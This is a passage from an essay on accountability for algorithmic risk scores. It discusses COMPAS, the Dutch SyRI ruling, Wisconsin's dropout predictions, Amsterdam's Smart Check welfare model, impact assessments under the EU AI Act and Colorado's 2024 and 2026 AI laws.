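The report given to judges must also state that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The court cited ProPublica's finding that Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly given a high score. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Both sides in a dispute like this can be right about the numbers, which is easier to see with loans.

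Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants and a model that gives each applicant a default risk of either 10 or 40 per cent. Both figures are accurate in both groups, and the lender refuses everyone at 40 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, at 10% risk | 50 | 80 |
| Refused, at 40% risk | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, out of 100 | 75 | 84 |
| Would repay but refused | 30 | 12 |
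| Share of good borrowers refused | 40% | 14% |

A good borrower in group A is almost three times as likely to be refused as one in group B, although the same score means the same risk in both groups. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite theorems showing that this conflict is general. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a model whose scores are equally accurate for both cannot also make these error rates equal, unless its predictions are perfect. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and an explanation of one person's score would not reveal that a choice was made.

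### A secret score in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked up to 17 categories of records from different agencies and gave points for each sign of possible fraud. One such sign was having several lock-up garages in the same neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. Anyone whose total reached a cutoff could be flagged in a risk report as worth investigating.

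The government insisted that SyRI only compared existing records using a "simple decision tree" and did not predict whether anyone would commit an offence. It had a point, because fraud has either happened or not, and an investigator can look for a fact that settles the matter. Nobody can investigate whether a loan applicant will repay.

People often had no chance to clear themselves, because they did not know that a report had been filed about them. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law did not require the government to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report. The government announced each project in the official gazette, and people could ask to see the register, where a report could remain for two years. The data used in a project, the warning signs and the model were all secret.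 The government would not disclose the model even to the court, arguing that people might adapt their behaviour.

The court therefore could not check the claim about a simple decision tree. It struggled to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. People without a report also could not know whether the government had processed their data properly. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court could not tell whether the system was biased against poorer people or immigrants.

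In February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, but found that SyRI's use was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case.

Secrecy that the Wisconsin court had tolerated was decisive in The Hague. This may be partly because the Dutch organisations challenged the whole law, so they did not have to prove that a secret score had changed one person's outcome. The legal grounds also differed, since Loomis relied on due process and the Dutch claimants on privacy. Their victory ended the scheme, but it did not give anyone with a risk report an explanation of why SyRI had flagged them.

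### How well do these predictions work?

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. COMPAS was no more accurate or fair, according to Wang, Kapoor and colleagues. A formula with two features was nearly as good as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Justice Abrahamson cited a similar result for a model based on sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests. Both results agree with Rudin's example of a three-rule model that matched COMPAS. These results do not show that the short formulas predict well, since all of these methods may be mediocre.

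Other events in people's lives have also proved hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 research teams used years of data on the same families to predict outcomes such as eviction, job loss and school grades. Even the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly beat a simple benchmark.

Wisconsin's schools look like an exception. In 2012 the state introduced a system that uses more than 40 features, including race, family income and test scores, to predict whether pupils will finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied almost a decade of its predictions. About 97 per cent of the pupils the system rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of those it rated high-risk.

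The system therefore ranks pupils well. But a teacher who assumed that high-risk pupils would not graduate on time would be wrong about seven in ten of them. Unlike refused borrowers, high-risk pupils stay in school, so the researchers could see whether they graduated. Some may have graduated because the school helped them, so seven in ten is not an exact measure of how many predictions were wrong.

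Pupils were not necessarily told about any of this. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin describe their shock at learning about the system late in their second-last year of high school. They objected that their skin colour counted towards the label, a problem that a pupil could not fix by correcting her file.

The predictions were meant to help more pupils graduate, but it is unclear whether they did. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label, who were otherwise very similar. The label may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −2 to 12, so it may have had no effect. An earlier randomised trial of such systems, in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, found a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no effect on suspensions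 or low grades. Wisconsin recommended that schools focus on high-risk pupils first but did not require it. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to help those pupils effectively.

Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state did not need individual scores. Using only facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and demographics, it could have chosen a group of pupils at least as suitable for help. Five schools account for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. The argument assumes that the available help works for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. It also depends on Wisconsin's districts being so segregated, and the researchers warn against applying it to a place like New York City. Where the argument holds, the state can give a school more money without labelling any child, and no pupil has a score to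 dispute.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) shows more generally that, in all but extreme cases, an agency trying to reach the people in greatest need gains more by screening more people than by improving its predictions. A government may therefore do more good by spending money on wider screening than on a better model.

### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The invented lender's system is an example. A college that admits everyone above a published test score does not use such a system. Nor does a college that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because that model copies past judgements instead of predicting an outcome.

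The researchers searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight important ones, including COMPAS, Upstart and HireVue. They looked for seven problems and found at least partial evidence of each one in every system. The seven include the hidden outcomes, the use of arrests to stand for crimes, the limits of prediction and the unequal errors.

A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A pupil may be very likely to leave school because her family is moving to another city, and tutoring won't change that. A decision can also change the predicted outcome. If a lender charges someone more because she seems risky, the higher payments make her more likely to default, and a default will then appear to confirm the score.

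Models also work less well in places unlike those their data came from. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions, was built from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. Some of the places that use it have less than a tenth of the rate of violent reoffending found in those cases, so its thresholds lead judges there to detain too many people. People also learn what a system rewards. Defendants assessed with COMPAS are asked whether they agree that some people must be treated roughly to send them a message, and they can easily guess the better answer.

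The remaining problem, and the one most directly related to accountability, is that letting people challenge decisions uses up the savings that made the system attractive. The institution has to explain its decisions, give access to the data and the model, and pay staff to review appeals. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues found no satisfactory way to contest decisions in any of the eight systems.

"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that systems that judge people by predicted risk fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. It says people should therefore presume these systems illegitimate until the developers show otherwise. But the evidence is uneven, and for the life-insurance system it was only partial or circumstantial on all seven of the paper's criticisms. The paper attributes such gaps partly to companies' secrecy and partly to a lack of research.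 The gaps are a good reason to make developers produce evidence, but they don't show that a particular system has failed.

The presumption is also easier to defend for some decisions than for others. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues would demand more of a court than of a travel agency choosing whom to send advertisements, because a defendant can't go to another court and has far more to lose. A lender falls in between, because a refused applicant can try another lender, although that doesn't help if all the lenders buy the same score.

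### What can be said for scores

Institutions that stop using risk scores have to decide some other way, and the usual alternatives have faults too. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe human judgement as noisy, costly and often biased. Fixed rules can be crude, and governments rarely test whether the rules work. The Wisconsin court worried that judges and corrections officers often rely on intuition or habit when deciding on treatment and supervision.

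A fixed model at least gives two people with the same record the same score, whichever officer is on duty. On average it may also predict better than an expert. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues of 56 years of research, which found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than clinicians' judgement. Dressel and Farid's finding that one commercial product did no better than untrained people conflicts with this less than it may seem to, because a formula can beat experts in many studies even if one product performs poorly.

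Outsiders can also test a score in ways they can't test a judge's intuition. ProPublica could measure errors by race because COMPAS scores were on record for thousands of defendants. In medicine, the company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Independent researchers measured 0.63 in 2021, where guessing would score 0.5. Epic later stopped selling the tool as a single version for all hospitals.

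But someone has to run the test. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's tool by then, and when Loomis's case reached the Wisconsin court in 2016, four years after the state chose COMPAS, it had not finished validating the tool on its own population. Testing is also weakest where people are refused, because no one sees what they would have done. A good average result helps justify a tool to the public, who want fewer crimes or cheaper loans, but it does little to justify a refusal to one of the 60 applicants who would have repaid.

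### Asking what would lower the risk

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) argues that the debate about accuracy and bias misses the more basic question of what risk assessment is for. In the 1920s, American professionals assessed offenders mainly to choose a treatment. From the 1970s, statistical tools relied on facts such as age and criminal record, which predict well but can't be changed. A court can use such a tool to decide whom not to release, but not to learn what would make release safer. Later tools added changeable facts such as employment and drug use, but their designers still chose these facts because they correlated with reoffending, not because they caused it.

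The difference between a predictor and a cause matters when an institution acts on the result. Suppose heavy policing in a neighbourhood leads both to more arrests and to more resentment of the police. Resentment will then predict arrest, and a court might order therapy for the resentment. But the therapy will not reduce arrests if the policing stays the same.

Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to suggest possible causes, then testing them, where possible by randomly assigning people to different measures and comparing the results. In a trial in Philadelphia, low-risk offenders under light supervision in the community committed fewer new crimes than those under intensive supervision. Courts rarely have evidence of this kind. One large survey found that only 16 per cent of evaluations of criminal-justice measures in the United States were randomised experiments.

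A defendant with a risk score of eight out of ten can only argue that the score is too high. If a trial showed that reminders bring people like him to court, he could ask why the judge wants to detain him instead of sending him reminders, and the judge would have to defend the policy.

The proposal has limits. Random assignment withholds a possibly useful measure from some people, which raises ethical objections, and a judge who must decide today can't wait years for a trial to finish. Trials also measure average effects, so the reminders may not work for a particular defendant. The proposal doesn't eliminate prediction either. The Philadelphia trial studied low-risk offenders, so someone had to predict which offenders were low-risk.

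## Can assessing a system's risks replace explaining its decisions?

The outsiders who tested COMPAS and Epic's sepsis tool compared predictions with outcomes, so they did not have to explain any single score. Some researchers therefore want the law to demand fewer explanations of individual decisions and focus on risk assessments, which study how a decision system may harm people.

### What an assessment contains

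The EU's AI Act divides this work between the company that builds a high-risk system and the institution that uses it. Their duties were postponed and now start in December 2027. The hypothetical lender built its own model, so it would have both sets of duties.

Article 9 requires the builder to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The builder must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then remove the risks it can, control the others and inform users about what remains. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand. The builder must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but Article 9 does not define "acceptable". If the lender had 10,000 applicants a year and accepted false entries in 1 per cent of their files, 100 applicants a year would have a false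 entry.

Article 27 requires some institutions to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score people for credit or for life and health insurance. The lender's assessment might look like this:

| Article 27 asks for | The lender might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it uses the system | We score every loan application and refuse anyone above 20 per cent |
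| How long and how often it will use it | Every working day, for about 10,000 applications a year |
| The kinds of people it may affect | Applicants, especially young people and recent immigrants, who often have short employment |
| The harms they may suffer | Refusal because of a false record, or because the model overstates one group's risk |
| Human oversight | A loan officer reviews scores from 15 to 25 per cent |
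| What it will do if harm occurs | Staff handle complaints and can suspend the model |

The applicant with a stranger's late payment in her file appears in the assessment as one of a group of people who may be harmed and as someone who might complain. The lender sends the results to a supervisory authority, which can also ask for the builder's technical documents. Neither article entitles her to a copy of the results or the documents. Public authorities must enter a summary of the results in an EU database, but private lenders don't have to. A non-binding recital suggests that institutions could consult representatives of the people affected. The builder of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance with the Act, without an outside examiner.

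### The case for testing

The philosopher Alex John London argued for testing over explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without being sure why it works. They rely on evidence that patients who take these drugs do better. London thinks hospitals should likewise choose diagnostic programs based on whether studies have shown them to be accurate for the task at hand.

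Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, add that explanations can give false reassurance. Some programs that read chest X-rays produce a heat map of the area that most influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia. That area may contain cloudy lung tissue, a sign of the disease, but also the edge of the heart and a quirk of the scanner. The map doesn't show which the program used, so a doctor is likely to assume it was the cloudy tissue. Ghassemi and colleagues consider such methods useful to developers looking for faults, but for decisions about individual patients they would rather rely on thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals.

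The doubts about explanations apply to lending too, since an applicant can misread a SHAP value as easily as a doctor can misread a heat map. The comparison with drugs is less convincing. A drug trial follows both the patients who get the drug and those who don't, but a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Doctors and patients also usually want the same result, whereas a lender may be content with a model that wrongly refuses some good borrowers.

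The lawyers Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale reached a similar conclusion from the applicant's side in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). Most people have too little time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation, and those whom automated decisions harm most are often the least able to use it. Edwards and Veale called it a "transparency fallacy" to assume that such a right gives people control. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, including the impact assessments it requires for risky uses of data. CK's lawsuits support their point, because few people would persist for years over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

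An assessment can help people who never complain. Of the invented lender's 100 wrongly refused applicants, 20 did not complain even after the informative letter. Suppose an assessor checks a random sample of 200 of the lender's 1,000 refusals, finds 20 false entries and traces 18 of them to a data supplier that confuses people with the same name. If the supplier then corrects its method at the lender's request, the lender could avoid about 90 wrongful refusals the next year, including those of people who would not have complained. Explaining each decision would have corrected mistakes one at a time without fixing the supplier's method.

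### What an assessment leaves out

The assessor can't recognise a false entry in an applicant's file just by looking at it, because a stranger's late payment looks the same as the applicant's own. She has to trace the entry to its source or ask the applicant, who may know immediately that the payment isn't theirs. She also can't tell from the lender's error rate which refusals to reverse. The lender would still have to recheck the files of this year's applicants or tell the applicants what was in them.

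In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski, a law professor, objects more broadly to relying on risk regulation, the kind of law that requires such assessments. Kaminski argues that describing the harms of AI as risks is a choice, with consequences familiar from environmental and safety law. Regulators tend to look for ways to fix a technology so that people can use it, and may not ask whether anyone should use it at all. Someone assessing the lender that counts applications made after midnight might check that the feature is equally accurate for men and women without asking whether it belongs in a credit decision. The AI Act avoids this problem for a few practices by banning them outright, but credit scoring is not one of them.

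Risk regulation also works best for harms that someone can count. An assessor can measure how often the lender wrongly refuses members of each group, but would find it much harder to measure the harm to the teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs because of scores nobody could explain to them. Kaminski also warns that regulators can present policy decisions as technical ones. Under Article 9, for example, a provider can record "acceptable residual risk" as if it were a test result, although someone had to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept.

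Finally, Kaminski points out that risk regulation usually isn't designed to compensate people for harm. If an authority orders the lender to correct its model, the applicant refused last year still gets neither a loan nor damages. When people can sue, a successful claim compensates them and gives the company a reason to prevent further harm. Kaminski finds that the form of risk regulation lawmakers usually apply to AI lacks this feedback from lawsuits.

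Some of these faults depend on how a law is written. Kaminski distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation, including one based on American environmental law that treats assessment as democratic oversight, and one in which organisations manage their own risks using standards such as NIST's. Before using the model, the lender could publish its assessment and let borrowers' groups dispute the 20 per cent threshold or the midnight feature, which no applicant can do effectively alone. But a refused applicant would still need the facts of her own case to challenge the decision.

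Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to those facts. She bases this right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent and pursue one's own interests within institutions that have power over one's life. People need to know an institution's rules before a decision so that they can plan, and afterwards they need to know how it applied them so that they can find mistakes and hold someone responsible. A report that the lender's model is accurate and unbiased would not help the applicant plan, find mistakes or hold anyone responsible.

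People can safely leave many things to inspectors, such as the treatment of their drinking water, without being able to explain them. But water quality doesn't depend on what each resident did last year, and residents don't have to plan their lives around the waterworks' rules. An applicant has to decide whether to pay off a debt or stay in a job, and an inspector can't decide that for her. The argument for explanation is therefore strongest where a decision depends on someone's own conduct and records. It is weaker for predictions from facts the person can neither change nor dispute, where knowing the rules in advance would mostly tell her what to expect. Karlan and Kugelberg, who deny a right to an explanation in most cases, would not accept the argument even where it is strongest.

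Vredenburgh's argument also doesn't justify giving people unreliable explanations, since someone who plans around a false reason is worse off than someone who knows she has none. Her disagreement with London and Ghassemi is smaller than it looks, because they were writing mainly about what doctors need to use a program well. Edwards and Veale's objection is harder to answer, because a person without time or expertise may have a right to an explanation and get nothing from it. An institution that takes the right seriously would probably have to provide an adviser along with the letter.

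### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare system that would satisfy both sides of this debate. Its Smart Check model was interpretable, and the city tested it extensively for bias. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published by Lighthouse Reports in 2025, describes the project in detail and includes the journalists' own analysis.

Smart Check predicted which welfare applications deserved an investigation. It did not reject anyone, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The model used 15 features, none of which recorded gender or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model designed to let people see how each feature affects the score. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find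 problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

To test for bias, the city had to decide what to measure. These are Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
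| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure but the last. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. That was a policy decision of the kind Kaminski has in mind, but Amsterdam made it openly and gave its reasons.

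The first version failed this test. When the city tried it on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants, it was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than citizens. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of people with Western ones.

The city then reweighted the past cases used for training. Among applicants who had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among those who hadn't, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between features common among non-Western applicants and deserving an investigation, and most of the difference between the groups disappeared after retraining. But the reweighting also substantially increased the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and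 the existing bias against full-time parents.

These results were good enough for a live trial. The City of Amsterdam wrote in the Dutch register of public algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

From June to August 2023, the model screened every new application. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original bias. The number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted it to fall, and investigators were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The city announced in late November that it was shelving the project. The Pulitzer Center, which supports investigative reporting, notes in its summary of the journalists'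 story that Amsterdam had followed emerging best practice and spent a great deal of time and money on the system.

Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved an investigation, whereas staff had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. If the two populations had differed only in that share, the correction would be

true odds = (0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

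which is a probability of about 9 per cent. A score that looked like a better-than-even chance of a problem would have meant roughly one chance in eleven. This is only a rough illustration, because staff may have missed cases and the populations probably differed in other ways. The city could have raised the threshold to reduce the number of investigations, but that would not necessarily have removed the new bias, which is harder to explain.

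The interpretable model did not prevent any of this. The city could see how each feature affected a score, but it had to compare results across groups to find out whom the model wrongly flagged. Smart Check therefore supports London's case for testing, though tests on past applications were not enough. It also partly answers Kaminski, because the results led the city to stop using the system. But the city had chosen to run these tests and act on them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

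Shelving Smart Check protected later applicants from its errors, but did not by itself help the people whom the city had needlessly investigated that summer. A woman among them could learn from the published figures that the model had wrongly flagged women more often, but not why it had flagged her. The staff's own screening was not a neutral alternative, since it had also led the city to investigate women needlessly more often than men.

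Lighthouse had to rely on the city for these numbers. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from releasing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the differences did not change the main findings.

### Colorado drops the assessments

Colorado wrote both approaches into law in 2024 and later removed one. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), its act was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on those who build and use "high-risk" systems. The act required risk management programmes and impact assessments, and it entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and an appeal.

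The law never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and the president singled it out in an executive order as an example of excessive state regulation. The court suspended enforcement on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and Colorado's attorney general, the National Law Review reports. Senators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Only one senator and six representatives voted against it in the final votes. The new law removed the duties concerning algorithmic discrimination at the centre of xAI's lawsuit, which made many of the company's claims moot.

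The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A summary by the law firm Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, lists the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments among the parts that legislators dropped.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
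| Risk management and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Account of an adverse decision | Principal reasons and the system's contribution | The decision and the system's role, in plain language within 30 days |
| Correction of false data | Yes | Yes, but not of predictions or scores |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

Under the new statute, an institution can describe a decision and the system's role in it without giving a reason. That is less of an explanation than the old statute required, so legislators did not exchange assessments for better explanations.

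The attorney general's office has tried to restore the reasons through its rules. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require institutions to give specific principal reasons. If a risk score was one of them, the institution would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. An institution that could not accurately explain why the system influenced a decision would not comply. This is close to the position on complex credit models that the CFPB withdrew in 2025, but the draft covers jobs, housing, education and other areas as well as loans.

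The August draft would help the applicant whose data includes a stranger's late payment. She could ask for her data, find the entry and dispute it. If the lender had got the entry from someone else and had no documents to support it, her word would be enough. The lender would then have to decide again using the corrected data, which federal law doesn't require, and she would get the loan.

The draft offers much less to an applicant whose file is correct but who thinks that 40 per cent overstates her risk. She can't have the prediction corrected, and a human review may be narrow. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store card because of her credit score. The reviewer confirms the refusal after checking that the system worked as intended, without examining the customer's evidence. If the lender's model overestimated the risk of everyone in the applicant's group, a reviewer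 who made only that check would find nothing wrong.

An impact assessment might have found that error, but the new law requires no one to look for it. Developers must tell their customers about a system's known limitations, which gives developers little reason to look for others. People can still sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and the new law divides fault between developers and the institutions that use their systems. But a claimant would first need evidence about how the system treated other people.

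The Colorado attorney general's office revised the draft rules on 6 October, and they were still not final at a public hearing on 26 October. The office must adopt them by 1 January, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The revised draft addresses the problem of the loan officer who almost always follows the score. If a decision-maker reviewed a system's output and reached the same result, the rules presume that the output influenced the decision, unless the institution shows otherwise. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this presumption also applies to officers who agreed with the system for independent reasons. The objection is fair, but the institution can show what its officer considered much more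 easily than an applicant can.

Crenshaw also wants institutions to disclose only the categories of data behind a score, not the score itself, which would deprive applicants of useful information. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes a hiring example from a comment by Kerry Thornhill. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that it counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record or question how the employer applied the rule. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations called the proposed rules a positive step, but warned that institutions could still use some provisions to avoid responsibility.

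Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure and review duties, and the act gives people no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually allow a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking it to court. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one additional employee. Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation often leaves injured people without compensation therefore also applies to this law, even though the law consists mostly of individual rights.

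The act excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so it may not cover a system like Smart Check. If that exclusion applied, a Colorado welfare agency could flag women for needless investigations more often than men, and the act would not require it to explain the flags to the women or measure the difference.
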